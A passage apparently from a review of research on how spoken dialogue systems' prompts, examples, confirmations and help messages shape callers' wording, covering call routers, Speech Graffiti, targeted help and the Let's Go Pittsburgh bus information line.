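When the system in study B could not use an employee's first answer, it asked a more specific question. In calls that began with an open question, second answers were routable more often than first answers, while in calls that began with the menu, they were routable less often. Witt and Williams suggested that callers learned nothing new from a second menu. They concluded that a service like this one should start with an open question and ask a directed one if that fails, which is how NJFun's learned policy began.

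Suhm tested a similar second prompt with thousands of callers to a large telecommunications provider. About 16 percent of those who heard the open question did not answer or gave an answer the system could not classify. They then heard a list of short phrases to choose from, such as "check your balance" and "make a payment". Suhm expected callers to copy both the wording and the length of the phrases, and average answer length fell from 7.7 to 2.9, presumably in words.

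The system rejected 39 percent of the shorter answers callers gave to the second prompt, compared with 14 percent of answers to the open question, and its accuracy in classifying answers fell from 78 to 68 percent. The callers who heard the second prompt included those with strong accents or noisy lines, whom the system had already failed once, so these figures don't mean that short answers are harder to recognize. About a fifth of the callers who heard the second prompt reached the right place, or roughly 3 of every 100 callers to the service. The prompt was useful, but it could do little for callers whose problem wasn't their wording.

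### What callers preferred

Witt and Williams write that callers who were less familiar with the task "preferred more guidance in the prompting". But they measured whether answers were routable, which doesn't establish preference, because a caller can answer a menu clearly while wishing for a different system.

Studies that asked people directly had more mixed results. In *Preference, perception, and task completion of open, menu-based, and directed prompts* (2003), Williams, Shaw and colleagues had each person try two versions of a retail company's call router and choose between them. One directed version scored highest on preference and task completion, but another directed version was the least preferred of all. The open version had the lowest task completion. Directed wording alone evidently does not make people like a prompt.

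In *Effects of Prompt Style when Navigating through Structured Data* (2001), Neeley, Mortati and colleagues had 60 people search a telephone directory service by voice. According to Witt and Williams, participants preferred choosing from several short lists to answering fewer open questions that covered more choices, so the quickest method was not necessarily their favorite.

McInnes, Nairn and colleagues compared three prompt styles for an automated banking service in 1999. According to Witt and Williams, one was fully open, one was somewhat more specific ("Main menu – which service do you require?") and one was directed, but none listed the available services. People felt more certain about how to select options with the directed style but expressed no clear overall preference. With the directed style, 69 percent asked for "help" on their first turn. Witt and Williams took this to mean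 that most callers will ask for a list of choices if they know how to get one, so they included such lists in their own prompts.

In Hone and Baber's home banking experiment, people completed an average of 2.6 of their four tasks when a spoken menu listed the choices and 1.1 when the system asked an open question. But the open version accepted only 27 words and phrases, so it often rejected answers that a call router could have used. In 23 of its 78 rejections, the person had used relevant words in a sentence that the grammar did not cover.

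In another 40 cases, the recognizer rejected a valid request. The person could try again in 35 of these cases, and in 18 of those they reworded the request instead of repeating it. A menu makes callers less likely to reword a valid request because they know that the phrase they used is on the list.

Menus take time. In an earlier modelling study, *Modelling the effects of constraint upon speech-based human–computer interaction*, Hone and Baber (1999) found that heavily restricted dialogues had difficulty matching the speed of freer ones, even when they assumed that the restrictions made recognition more accurate, because the extra steps took longer than the avoided errors would have.

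### Examples that taught callers to use sentences

An example can show callers how much to say, which an open question leaves unclear. In *Say it Like You Mean it*, Sheeder and Balogh (2003) tested this on the first prompt of a call router. They put the examples either before or after the question, and worded them either as keywords or phrases or as more natural questions and statements. Natural examples placed before the question significantly improved routing.

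A keyword example for a telephone company might be "billing", and a natural one might be "I have a question about a charge on my bill". The natural example makes the prompt longer and encourages longer answers, which designers in the early 1990s had tried to avoid. But an answer modeled on it is more likely to contain both an action and an object. Placing the example first lets callers hear it before they start to answer, since those who interrupt the prompt or answer quickly may never hear an example at the end.

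Study B did not find the same benefit from placement. With "what would you like to do?", 72 percent of answers were routable when the examples came first and 73 percent when they came after a pause. With "please tell me the reason for your call", the figure was 67 percent either way. These results do not support Witt and Williams's conclusion that examples work better before the question.

The two studies may be compatible. All of study B's examples were full sentences, so it could not compare them with keywords. Its callers were employees who mostly knew what to ask for, so they may not have needed examples, and those who answered at once never heard the delayed ones. Study B also had a person judge whether an answer contained enough information, so it would miss any benefit from making answers easier for software to recognize.

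### The advice in design manuals

Nuance, which sold speech recognizers, included this kind of steering in its standard instructions to developers. Its *Designing prompts* advises them to plan prompts and grammars together, because well-designed prompts can lead people to use words already in the grammar. It explains that most callers either give the requested item alone or build an answer from the wording of the question. Asked "What is your departure city?", most will say only "Miami", but some will say "My departure city is Miami". If the question is "What city will you leave from?", few will use the word "departure", and more will say "leaving Miami" or "I'm leaving from Miami".

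The guide also recommends putting the word callers need at the end of a prompt, because one that begins "Say 'help' now" may lead them to say "help now". It advises against talking about "booking a flight" and later calling it "reserving a ticket". *Getting Users to Do What We Want*, Susan Hura's column in Speech Technology, similarly recommends telling people what they can say when a conversational question would invite answers outside the grammar.

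For open questions, Nuance's *Natural language dialog design* recommends adding examples callers can mimic, preferably one statement and one question. Its model prompt for an appliance repair line asks what the problem is, pauses, and then offers "My dryer isn't drying my clothes" and a question about rinsing dishes. These are natural sentences, as Sheeder and Balogh recommended, but they come after the question. In *Using Natural Language Conventions in the User Interface Design of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Brems, Rabin and Waggett (1995) had recommended a similar order for an automated operator service. They found that a question, a brief pause and then a list of keywords suited both experienced and new callers.

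Nuance also warns developers to collect sample answers with the same prompts planned for the finished service. Developers train the router's statistical model on those answers, so it reflects the prompts that produced them. If a company collected its data with "How may I help you?" and later switched to a prompt with examples, callers might use sentence forms that were rare in the data. Steering callers during data collection therefore also affects which answers the system later recognizes well.

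Nuance's *Predicting caller responses* also tells developers to adapt the system to callers, by reviewing the finished dialogue from the caller's point of view and adding to the grammar any plausible answers they had missed. When a service confirms a request, it should also avoid its own internal labels. A caller who has said that nothing happens when they click to check email may answer "no" to a question about "email connectivity", even though the system has classified the problem correctly.

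### A program that tests prompts on callers

A developer who follows this advice still has to guess which wording will work best. Knott and colleagues proposed letting the system find out. They wrote that small differences in wording could make a substantial difference to performance, and that testing prompts by hand was slow and could disrupt a working service. Their method has these steps:

1. The program selects one point in the call, such as the opening question, and retrieves several possible prompts from a library. They can differ in wording, in the announcement that comes first, or in the length of the pause before any examples.
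2. It sets a test period for each prompt, such as a week or a thousand calls. It can also alternate prompts from one caller to the next.
3. It plays each prompt to real callers and records what happens. It might record whether the answer contained both an action and an object, or whether the system could route the call without asking another question.
4. It compares the results, installs the most successful prompt and moves on to the next point in the call.

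If the company measures success by the share of answers that the router can match to an action and an object, the score for a prompt *p* is:

S(p) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here, *n* is the number of callers who heard the prompt, and each *m* is 1 if the router matched that caller's answer and 0 if it did not. The program chooses the prompt with the highest score. The recognizer and the router's word lists can stay the same throughout the test, so apart from chance and differences in who calls, the score changes only when callers answer differently. The program therefore selects the prompt that best leads callers to give answers the router can match.

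Suppose that 1,000 callers hear "How may I help you?" and the router matches 620 answers. Another 1,000 hear "What is the purpose of your call?" and it matches 680. Switching to the second prompt gains about 60 matches per thousand calls with no improvement in the recognizer. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 callers per prompt, but it easily could with 100. Testing many prompts also makes it more likely that the best score was partly due to luck, as the score of NJFun's learned policy on its training calls seems to have been.

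Alternating prompts between callers is the safest of the suggested schedules. If each prompt runs for a week, one of them may get the week when bills arrive, and a change in why people are calling could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The current prompt may also have an unfair advantage if the company trained the router on answers to it, since a new prompt could produce clear answers in forms that were rare in the training data.

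A bigger difficulty is that a match can be wrong. Suppose a prompt gives "I'd like to pay my bill" as an example, and some callers who want to dispute a charge copy it because it is close enough. The router finds an action and an object, so the prompt's score goes up, but the callers reach the wrong department. In his Speech Technology article, Suhm recommends following each call through to the conversation with an agent, because only then is it clear whether the router sent the caller to the right place. Knott and colleagues allow a company to choose other measures, but their main examples are matches and calls routed without a further question, which can both be counted automatically without checking whether the caller got help.

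AT&T's *Evaluating prompt alternatives for speech-enabled applications*, a later patent from the same family, records that the original application became a US patent in May 2006. Neither document reports test results, so they show that a telephone company considered the method worth protecting, but not how well it worked or whether SBC used it.

Knott and colleagues also suggested repeating the tests, perhaps every six months, because people's behavior changes as they get used to a system's prompts. A caller who needed an example at first might later find it tedious. Callers also bring habits from other companies' systems. Parloa, which sells automated voice agents, reports that people who phone automated lines often say only two words, because they have learned that speaking naturally does not work. If a router needs a whole sentence, its prompt also has to overcome that habit.

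## Speech Graffiti and targeted help: teaching callers a restricted language

Callers carry speaking habits from one telephone system to another, usually by accident. Around 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get callers to do this deliberately. They designed a small spoken language that many information services could share, so that someone who had learned it for movie listings could also use it for flights. They called it Speech Graffiti, after Graffiti, the simplified alphabet that people learned so that Palm handheld computers could read their writing.

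Rosenfeld, Zhu and colleagues, in *Towards a Universal Speech Interface*, placed Speech Graffiti between ordinary English and fixed menus. Ordinary English was hard for recognizers to handle and gave callers no idea what a system could do, while menus were slow and rigid. Speech Graffiti let the caller lead and asked no questions, so callers had no prompts to copy and had to know the language before they started. The researchers planned a tutorial of 5 to 15 minutes and expected the effort to become worthwhile as people used the language with more services.

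### One query in English and in Speech Graffiti

Suppose a caller wants to know when *Sweet Home Alabama* is playing at the Galleria. In Speech Graffiti, the caller makes a series of short statements, each naming a slot and giving its value, and then asks about the slot whose value is missing.

| Ordinary English | Speech Graffiti | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| "... playing at the Galleria?" | "Theater is Galleria" | Searches only that theater |
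| "... *Sweet Home Alabama* ..." | "Title is Sweet Home Alabama" | Searches only for that movie |
| "When is ..." | "What are the show times?" | Reads out the times |

To handle the English question, a program has to work out that "when" refers to show times and that "Sweet Home Alabama" is a movie, not a place. In Speech Graffiti, the caller supplies this information by saying "title" and "show times". A developer building a flight service could keep the same sentence forms and change the slots, so a caller would say "Flight number is 12, what is departure time".

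A few keywords work in every service. "Options" lists the slots a caller can talk about, "more" continues a long list, "where was I?" repeats what the caller has specified so far, and "start over" clears those specifications. If a caller asks about *Sweet Home Alabama* and then about comedies at another theater without saying "start over" in between, the system will still search for *Sweet Home Alabama*.

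Rosenfeld and colleagues first tried the language on 15 people, who heard a 100-second recorded introduction. About half also had two minutes of personal instruction. Ten people produced a correct query on the first or second try and three more within seven tries, while the other two needed further help. This early version required callers to end each query with "go!", and almost all of them forgot at least once. Callers to a later version did not have to say it.

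The researchers also wanted the system's messages to "entrain the user", or lead callers to adopt its wording. When a caller asked for help, the system played the phrases to use, with a quick "da-da-da" in place of each value, as in "title is da-da-da", instead of explaining that callers could ask about a title or a theater. Even so, 11 of the 15 people said "movie" where the introduction had used "title". The program accepted both words, so this did no harm, but it suggests that a word people already prefer can be hard to replace by example.

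### Twenty-three callers and two movie lines

In *Speech Graffiti vs. Natural Language* (2004), Tomko and Rosenfeld compared Speech Graffiti with an existing service that accepted ordinary English. Twenty-three people, mostly Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, phoned both services for information about movies in Pittsburgh and attempted eight tasks with each. Most spent 10 to 15 minutes on the Speech Graffiti tutorial, and about five minutes trying out a system that accepted ordinary English before using the ordinary-English movie line.

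| Measure | Speech Graffiti | Ordinary English |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Average turns per completed task | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Average time per completed task | 67.9 s | 71.3 s |
| Word error rate | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Utterances misunderstood, average per person | 26.6% | 50.7% |

Seventeen of the 23 people preferred Speech Graffiti, and on average they rated it higher on all six qualities in the questionnaire, including accuracy and speed. They took about twice as many turns to finish a task with Speech Graffiti, partly because it read out lists in small pieces, but the turns were short.

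The English service misunderstood about half of what people said, so the comparison shows that most of these students would rather learn a small language than be misunderstood that often. It doesn't show what they would have chosen if the English service had worked well. Tomko and Rosenfeld acknowledged that consistently low error rates might make Speech Graffiti unnecessary, but they did not expect such rates soon. They also argued that developers would still have to teach an English-language system what the words meant in each new service.

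### The people who could not keep to the language

In *Speech Graffiti habitability*, Tomko and Rosenfeld used the same calls to measure habitability, meaning how easily people can stay within the language a system accepts. They removed about a tenth of the original recordings because of noise, unintelligible speech or talk unrelated to the task. This left 3,626 utterances, each a stretch of speech that the system had sent to the recognizer. Of these, 82 percent fitted the language completely.

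Callers varied widely around the average. The most fluent caller kept to the language in 98.6 percent of utterances and the least fluent in 41.1 percent. Those above 80 percent completed an average of 6.9 of the eight tasks, compared with 3.5 for those below, so Tomko and Rosenfeld made 80 percent their target for everyone.

The six people who preferred the English service had the highest error rates with Speech Graffiti and completed the fewest tasks with it. They made up about a quarter of the group but produced 45 percent of the utterances that did not fit the language. Most of them improved during the session, but even in the second half, none spoke within the language more than 80 percent of the time. Tomko and Rosenfeld later described these six as unable to learn the language well enough to use it proficiently. Some people finished the tutorial, said they understood the system and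 then forgot what to say as soon as the call began.

Recognition errors may have made learning harder by leading callers to give up correct phrases. But poor recognition alone probably does not explain the six, because four of them, and nobody else in the study, had fewer word errors in ordinary English than in Speech Graffiti.

About a fifth of the deviations were ordinary English questions, such as "When is *Austin Powers* playing at Showcase West?" Another 15 percent were slot names alone, such as "show times" without "what are the". In about a third of those cases, callers seem to have picked up the mistake from the system. When they asked for "options", it read out a bare list such as "show time, day, genre", and they repeated a name from the list. The original design had avoided this by putting each slot name in a complete phrase.

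Even callers who broke the rules tended to speak simply. They dropped openings such as "can you give me", which people used with the English service. Tomko and Rosenfeld counted 94 patterns of ordinary English among the Speech Graffiti calls and about 580 among calls to the English service. Those totals exaggerate the difference, because callers to the English service used ordinary English throughout, so they had many more chances to vary it. The missing openings are better evidence that knowing a system is limited makes people simplify their speech.

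### Rejecting conversational speech

Later in 2004, Tomko and Rosenfeld tried teaching people during the call. For *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, they ran a Wizard of Oz study in which the only instruction on wording was to "speak simply". The system rejected conversational or complicated requests and accepted plain, factual ones. All participants adapted well enough to complete their tasks, and their comments afterward showed that they had kept the acceptable form in mind.

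This fits Zoltan-Ford's finding that rejecting people's phrasing changed it much more than setting an example did. But simple speech is an easier target than Speech Graffiti. Someone who shortens "Could you tell me what's on at the Manor?" to "movies at the Manor" is speaking simply, but still has to learn to say "theater is Manor".

### Accepting looser phrasing and repeating it correctly

For their next system, the researchers tried to teach the language without rejecting so many requests. *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti* (Tomko and Rosenfeld, 2006) describes two changes to the movie line. The researchers expanded the grammar by hand, using examples from earlier callers, so that it accepted many ordinary English requests. They also changed the confirmations. When a caller said "genre is drama", the original system repeated only the value, "drama". The new one repeated the whole phrase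 in correct Speech Graffiti, whatever wording the caller had used.

For example, a caller could ask, "Could you tell me what movies are showing at the Manor?" The program translated this into a query about movies with "Manor" as the theater and confirmed it in the form "theater is ...". The researchers hoped that callers would gradually pick up this form through priming.

The larger grammar still accepted an English request only if its parts came in an order that the program could match directly to Speech Graffiti. It did not accept "When does flight 12 depart?" because the flight number separates "when does" from "depart," and both are needed to request the departure time.

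Tomko and Rosenfeld gave two main reasons for teaching callers Speech Graffiti even when a system already understood ordinary requests. Writing the English grammar took a lot of work, which developers would have to repeat for each service, whereas Speech Graffiti was a standard language that was easy to move between services. Callers who had learned it also tended to have fewer errors. The plan was for people to learn on a tolerant system and later use stricter ones.

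### Why it did not work

Fifteen men and 14 women, all native speakers of American English, tested the new version. The researchers chose people with little programming experience because they considered programmers much more likely to succeed with the language, although the differences they had reported in 2004 were not statistically significant.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One used the original system after a five-minute tutorial, another used the new system after the same kind of tutorial, and the third used the new system without a tutorial. Each person had 40 minutes to work through 15 tasks, which the instructions presented in a way meant to encourage people to use their own words.

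| Measure | Original system | New system, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances that fitted Speech Graffiti | 64.6% | 63.8% |
| Average tasks completed, out of 15 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

The new confirmations did not make people more likely to use the language. Neither difference in the table was statistically significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in the time or turns they needed per completed task.

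Tomko and Rosenfeld's explanation was that callers had little reason to change. They could get the information they wanted by asking in ordinary English, and this influenced them more than hearing the correct form. The system carried out their requests whether or not they copied its phrasing, which was not true for Zoltan-Ford's restricted group.

The explanation is convincing, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would have kept the new confirmations and rejected ordinary English from some callers. The combined figure for the new system also includes people who had no tutorial, while everyone who used the original system had one. If the tutorial helped, the new confirmations could have made up for its absence in the third group, and the combined average would not show it. With only 29 people, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

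The confirmations may also have been teaching the wrong part of the language, because they repeated statements of the form "slot is value", which participants already handled better than questions. The most common problem was that participants kept asking questions in ordinary English. Novices seemed to take the rule "what is" plus a slot name as a general instruction to ask about the slot. Tomko and Rosenfeld proposed replacing "what is" with "list", because they expected a plain command to be easier to learn.

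The larger grammar did not teach people to speak to a stricter system, but they completed somewhat more tasks with it. This may have been a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm. A company that only wanted callers to find a movie might reasonably have kept the grammar and stopped trying to teach them.

The researchers instead planned more obvious corrections. If someone asked in ordinary English what was showing at the Manor, the system would reply, "I think you meant: 'theater is Manor theater, what are the movies?'" Brennan's results with explicit questions give some reason to expect this to work better, but her participants only had to replace a noun, while these callers had to rebuild a whole sentence. Tomko and Rosenfeld continued their work on the language in *Shaping to convergence* (2006), subtitled "Experiments with Speech Graffiti".

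### Telling people what went wrong

A system can also wait until a request fails and then help the person fix it. *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Hockey, Lemon and colleagues, tested this in 2003 with a simulated robotic helicopter. People spoke commands to it through a computer, not a telephone, and watched its position on a map.

The difficulty is that a recognizer has to know what someone said before it can explain what was wrong with it. Hockey and colleagues used two recognizers at once. The main one had a strict grammar and was accurate when people kept to it. The backup used a language model, so it could guess at wording outside the grammar. If the main recognizer rejected a command and the backup produced words that the system could not interpret, a separate program constructed a help message in up to three parts:

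1. **What the system heard.** The message repeated the backup recognizer's guess.
2. **What the problem was.** The program checked whether the start of the command was missing, whether it contained an unknown word, or whether it used a known word in an unsupported way. For example, the helicopter could "zoom in", but not "zoom in on the red car".
3. **What to say instead.** The program looked for usable words in the failed command and chose an example containing them. Someone who said "fly over to the hospital" might hear the suggestion "fly to the hospital", which leaves out the unknown word "over".

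The program also tried to match the type of request, so that someone who asked a question would get a question as an example. Otherwise, people might conclude that the system did not accept questions.

Twenty members of the Stanford University community, none of whom had used a spoken dialogue system before, tried to complete five tasks. One group received the help messages, while the other saw only "not recognized" when a command failed. The researchers judged performance mainly by the first and last tasks, which asked people to find something and then land the helicopter.

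On the first task, 11 percent of the people with help gave up, compared with 45 percent of those without it. Overall, people gave up on 6 percent of trials with help and 39 percent without it. The 45 percent figure includes two people who gave up on every task, whom Hockey and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

People with help were also more successful by the strictest standard, which required the transcript to show that they had met every goal. On the first task, 44 percent of people with help succeeded, compared with 18 percent of those without it. On the last task, 89 percent succeeded with help and 40 percent without. Among those who finished, people with help were faster, especially at the start, but this comparison includes only a few people without help because so many of them had failed.

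Speech Graffiti's confirmations and the targeted help messages both gave callers an example to copy, but the help messages came when callers needed another way to make a request. That probably made callers pay more attention to the example. The help messages also reused some of the caller's own words, so the caller had less to change.

However, the experiment compared detailed help with almost none. A message that gave only the example might have worked as well without the diagnosis, and Hockey and colleagues left this question for later research. They also measured whether people finished their tasks, not how closely their wording came to match the grammar, so their results can't be compared directly with the 63.8 percent for Speech Graffiti.

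The messages depend on a guess that is likely to contain mistakes. Komatani, Ikeda and colleagues (2009), in *Ranking Help Message Candidates Based on Robust Grammar Verification Results*, later noted that when people go outside a grammar, the recognizer often gets important words wrong or misses them. Hockey and colleagues had little data for training their backup recognizer, so they wrote rules that relied on patterns it could detect even when other words were wrong. Their results suggest that the help can be useful even when the guess is poor.

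### What people learned from months of use

Most experiments on steering speech lasted one or two sessions, but Levow's *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System* (2003) followed callers for several months. She analyzed more than 60 hours of calls to a telephone service that handled email, calendars, weather and stock quotes. The system accepted several ways of making most requests. New users received a wallet-sized card with examples of common commands, but otherwise learned mostly by using the system.

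The callers included 14 novices, four experts who had helped develop the system, and guests who tried a public demonstration once. Levow found that about 20 percent of the guests' utterances contained a word or sentence form the system could not accept, compared with 7.4 percent of the novices' and 0.8 percent of the experts'.

Recognition of the novices' speech improved quickly, mostly because their use of unacceptable wording fell significantly after the first hundred utterances. Their vocabulary narrowed from an average of 54 different words in every hundred they spoke to 35. The experts used about 50, although they did not use more of the system's services. The novices seem to have settled on a few phrases that worked and stopped trying others, rather than learning more of what the system could understand.

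The callers did not all settle on the same phrases. Levow estimated that any two novices shared only about half their vocabulary, and argued that systems should therefore accept a range of wording. This suggests that one standard language may not come naturally to everyone, but people may still be able to learn one. These callers were free to choose their own words, and most of the Speech Graffiti students managed with a fixed set of sentence forms.

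Some of the novices' early mistakes came from the system's speech. It read their email aloud, including many words outside its recognizer's vocabulary, and callers tried those words in commands. They also tried "cancel" to stop various activities because it stopped an email from being sent. Levow suggested making commands consistent across services and perhaps reading email in a different synthetic voice, so that callers would not take the emails' wording as examples of what to say.

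Novices who learned acceptable words were still less successful than the experts. After Levow excluded errors caused by unacceptable wording, the recognizer failed on 18 percent of the novices' utterances and 10 percent of the experts'. Many of the remaining problems came from speaking too soon, speaking too slowly or pausing for too long. Prompts that supply the right words do little to correct these habits, and callers cannot learn from a correctly worded confirmation that their timing was wrong.

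## Let's Go: changing the prompts on a public bus information line

While Tomko and Rosenfeld were teaching students Speech Graffiti, colleagues at Carnegie Mellon were building Let's Go, a telephone service that gave bus times for Pittsburgh. They designed it for people who often have trouble with speech systems, and first used it to study elderly callers and non-native English speakers. It then became a public service, which let researchers change its prompts and see how callers who needed bus times responded.

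### Repeating a request in words the system could handle

*Non-Native Users in the Let's Go!! Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2004) reported a word error rate of 20.4 percent for native speakers and 52.0 percent for non-native speakers. Accents caused much of the difference, but wording also contributed. Native speakers identified a bus stop by naming two streets, while many non-native speakers first said "the intersection of", and "intersection" was not in the language model. Others asked for the "bus timing" instead of the schedule. Fourteen percent of non-native speakers' utterances contained a word outside the system's vocabulary, compared with 5.9 percent for native speakers.

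Raux and Eskenazi first tried changing the system. They added 1,308 sentences from non-native callers to the language model's training data, which cut the share of unknown words by more than half. But the word error rate for non-native speakers fell only to 47.8 percent, so most of the problem was probably pronunciation. Learning better wording would also help these callers only so much, since they would still have an accent.

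They also tried helping callers learn the system's wording. Designers usually did this by putting the right words in the prompts, but a non-native speaker may not know those words, or may avoid them because they are hard to pronounce. Raux and Eskenazi therefore wanted each correction to stay close to what the caller had said. They wrote 35 sentences that the system could handle, and a program used them as follows:

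1. It compared the recognizer's output with each sentence and counted the words it would have to add, remove or replace. Places, times and route numbers counted for more than other words.
2. It chose the closest sentence. If that sentence mentioned the same places, times and routes as the caller but differed by at least one word, the system said "Did you mean" and then the sentence, stressing the words that differed.
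3. If the caller said yes, the program carried on as if the caller had spoken the sentence. If the caller said no, it dropped the suggestion.

In one call, the recognizer returned "I want to go the airport", and the system asked, "Did you mean: I want to go TO the airport?" The suggested sentence differed from the recognizer's output by one word, whereas "I want to leave from the airport" would have differed by two. The caller may have said "to" and the recognizer may have missed it. In that case, the correction would have taught the caller nothing, but it still saved the request.

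In a small pilot study, the method worked well when the recognizer made only a few mistakes, mostly in minor words such as "to". When the recognizer got place names wrong, callers had to reject one bad suggestion after another, in a synthetic voice that non-native speakers found hard to follow. Raux and Eskenazi expected the corrections to help callers learn the right phrases, but they did not measure whether callers later used them.

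### Callers with a bus to catch

The Port Authority of Allegheny County, which runs Pittsburgh's buses, tried the experimental system in the fall of 2004 and decided it could answer the phone when no operators were on duty. Until then, people who called at night heard a recording telling them to call back during business hours. Let's Go took over these calls in March 2005.

Raux, Langner and Bohus describe calls from the street and from rooms with loud televisions or crying babies in *Let's Go Public!*. Over the first three weeks, the word error rate was 68 percent, and still 60 percent excluding noise and remarks to other people. Callers got the information they needed 43.3 percent of the time. Under more controlled conditions, the same recognition engine had word error rates of 17 percent for native speakers and 43 percent for non-native speakers.

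The researchers had expected difficult conditions, so they had made the public version stricter. The experimental system had used mixed initiative, but the public one asked separately for a departure place, a destination and a time, and confirmed each answer before going on. The researchers accepted that this would be slow and might frustrate experienced callers.

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, tested how well volunteers represent such callers. They had 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh phone Let's Go from a laboratory, and compared their calls with four days of calls from the public. The system got far enough to give an answer in 80.7 percent of the volunteers' calls and 67 percent of the public's. The public interrupted and asked for help more often. Most public callers answered "What can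 I do for you?" with a route number, while volunteers often began with a departure place, perhaps because they worked from maps that showed where each trip started.

The wording of that first question strongly affected what callers said. In August and September 2005, the Let's Go team tried three opening prompts on about 1,000 calls each (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006, *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*).

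| Opening prompt | Average first answer | First answers not understood | Calls completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?" | 1.7 s | 32.2% | 54.9% |
| "What bus information are you looking for?" | 1.8 s | 28.9% | 52.4% |
| "What can I do for you?" | 2.8 s | 52.9% | 51.5% |

With the first prompt, the system accepted only bus numbers and places. With the other two, it also accepted whole questions, such as when the next bus left for downtown. The 24-percentage-point gap between "What bus information are you looking for?" and "What can I do for you?" therefore came from the wording alone. Many callers took the former as a question about which route they wanted and gave just a number.

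Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they completed their calls. After two failed answers, the system always switched to the most specific question, so a poor opening prompt usually delayed the caller by only a turn or two. A prompt can evidently make first answers much easier to understand with little effect on whether callers get their bus information.

When Let's Go did not understand an answer, it often said "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and then gave examples of what to say. Callers tended to start talking right after the apology, so they missed the examples. In early 2006 the team removed the apology, shortened the prompts and added specific advice, such as to speak louder or more briefly. Callers then recovered from 24.1 percent of failures on their next try, up from 19.8 percent. Raux and colleagues had noticed that callers picked up example phrases more often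 than they benefited from general explanations, but the team made too many changes at once to show how much the examples contributed.

Some callers responded to errors by speaking loudly or pronouncing each word too carefully. The system understood them less often when they did, though the errors may have caused this way of speaking as well as resulted from it. In *Prosodic entrainment in an information-driven dialog system*, Fandrianto and Eskenazi (2012) later tested three ways of getting people to stop. All three worked better than doing nothing, and people stopped shouting more readily than they stopped over-pronouncing.

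### Four ways to ask where someone is going

Carnegie Mellon also let outside researchers run experiments on the live service, which by the time of Eskenazi, Black and colleagues' *Let's Go Lab* had answered more than 52,000 calls. Stoyanchev and Stent, at Stony Brook University, used it for what they believed was the first study of whether real users of a live dialogue system adapt to its wording. For two months in all, they ran four versions of the prompts and analyzed 2,184 calls. The prompts about the destination were:

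| Version | Question | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| "Going" throughout | "Where are you going to?" | "Going to X, is this correct?" |
| "Going" in the question only | "Where are you going to?" | "To X, is this correct?" |
| No verb of travel | "What is the place of your arrival?" | "X, is this correct?" |
| "Go" throughout | "Where do you want to go to?" | "You want to go to X, is this correct?" |

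The prompts about the departure place followed the same pattern, with "leaving" or "leave" in place of "going" or "go". In every version, callers could answer with a place name or a full sentence.

When callers used one of these verbs with a place, they tended to use the form they had heard. The percentages below show how often they chose the "-ing" form, with the number of uses in parentheses.

| System's wording | "Leaving" instead of "leave" | "Going" instead of "go" |
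|---|---|---|
| "Leaving" and "going" throughout | 74.5% (55) | 84.4% (45) |
| No verb of travel | 61.3% (31) | 66.6% (21) |
| "Leave" and "go" throughout | 43.0% (42) | 46.5% (43) |

The version without these verbs provides a baseline, which Zoltan-Ford's experiment lacked. Callers already preferred "leaving". Hearing it strengthened that preference by about 13 percentage points, and hearing "leave" weakened it by about 18. As in Gustafson and colleagues' Swedish experiment, the system's wording influenced which of two words with the same meaning people used, but these callers were not taking part in a laboratory task.

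The two versions that asked "Where are you going to?" differed only in their confirmations, so they provide another good test. Callers used a verb in 15.7 percent of their replies to a confirmation that contained one, compared with 3.9 percent when it said only "To X" or "From X". Most callers can answer a confirmation with yes or no, so the wording probably affected mainly those who were correcting a mistake.

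### Whether the copying helped the recognizer

Stoyanchev and Stent went further and concluded that prompts could lead people into "producing utterances conducive to task success". Their reason was that the recognizer used the words around a place name to help identify it, so "going to Oakland" might be easier or harder to recognize than "Oakland" alone. They counted how often the recognizer found a place name in answers to the destination question:

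| Version | Destination recognized |
|---|---|
| "Going" throughout | 72.2% |
| "Going" in the question only | 77.4% |
| No verb of travel | 74.5% |
| "Go" throughout | 82.0% |

The "go" version did significantly better than the version with "going" throughout and the one with no verb of travel. Callers copying the verbs from the prompts can explain very little of this difference, because they hardly ever used them. Only 3 percent of all replies to the location questions and confirmations contained both a place and one of the verbs. In direct answers to the questions, callers used a verb at most 2.4 percent of the time, whichever version they heard.

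The choice between "go" and "going" probably doesn't explain the difference of almost ten points in recognition rate between the versions of the destination question. The researchers found a verb in only two or three of every 100 answers. Even if the recognizer had missed the place in every answer with "going" and found it in every answer with "go", the rates would have differed by only two or three points. The researchers counted verbs in the recognizer's output, which would have missed some, but it would have to have missed about three out of four for verbs to account for the whole difference.

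The "go" prompts may have helped in some way other than getting callers to copy the verb, for example by making them pause less or add fewer extra words. The prompts could still be useful to a designer in that case. To test whether copying the verb was the reason, the researchers would have needed to compare recognition of answers that used the system's verb with recognition of answers that did not.

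The two versions that asked "Where are you going to?" differed by 5.2 points, about half the gap between the best and worst versions. Callers had already heard different confirmations of their departure place, which might have influenced them, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance. The "go" version was not significantly better than the second of these two versions either. For departure places, recognition ranged only from 61.0 to 66.0 percent, with no significant differences.

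The measure also counted any place name, whether or not it was the right one. In a sample call from Stoyanchev and Stent's paper, the caller gives the destination as Oakland, and the system replies, "Going to Waterfront. Is this correct?" This would count as a recognized destination. A prompt that led the recognizer to return more wrong places could therefore score well, even though the caller would have to correct each one. Stoyanchev and Stent did not report how often callers completed their calls with each version, and the earlier test of opening prompts gives little reason to assume that better recognition would mean more completed calls.

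The evidence that callers copied the system is much stronger. Levitan (2013), in *Entrainment in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, cited the study as one reason to think that a system could get people to speak in ways that suit a recognizer. Levitan proposed, for example, that the system lower its own voice when a caller was speaking too loudly.

### A deliberate mistake about the time

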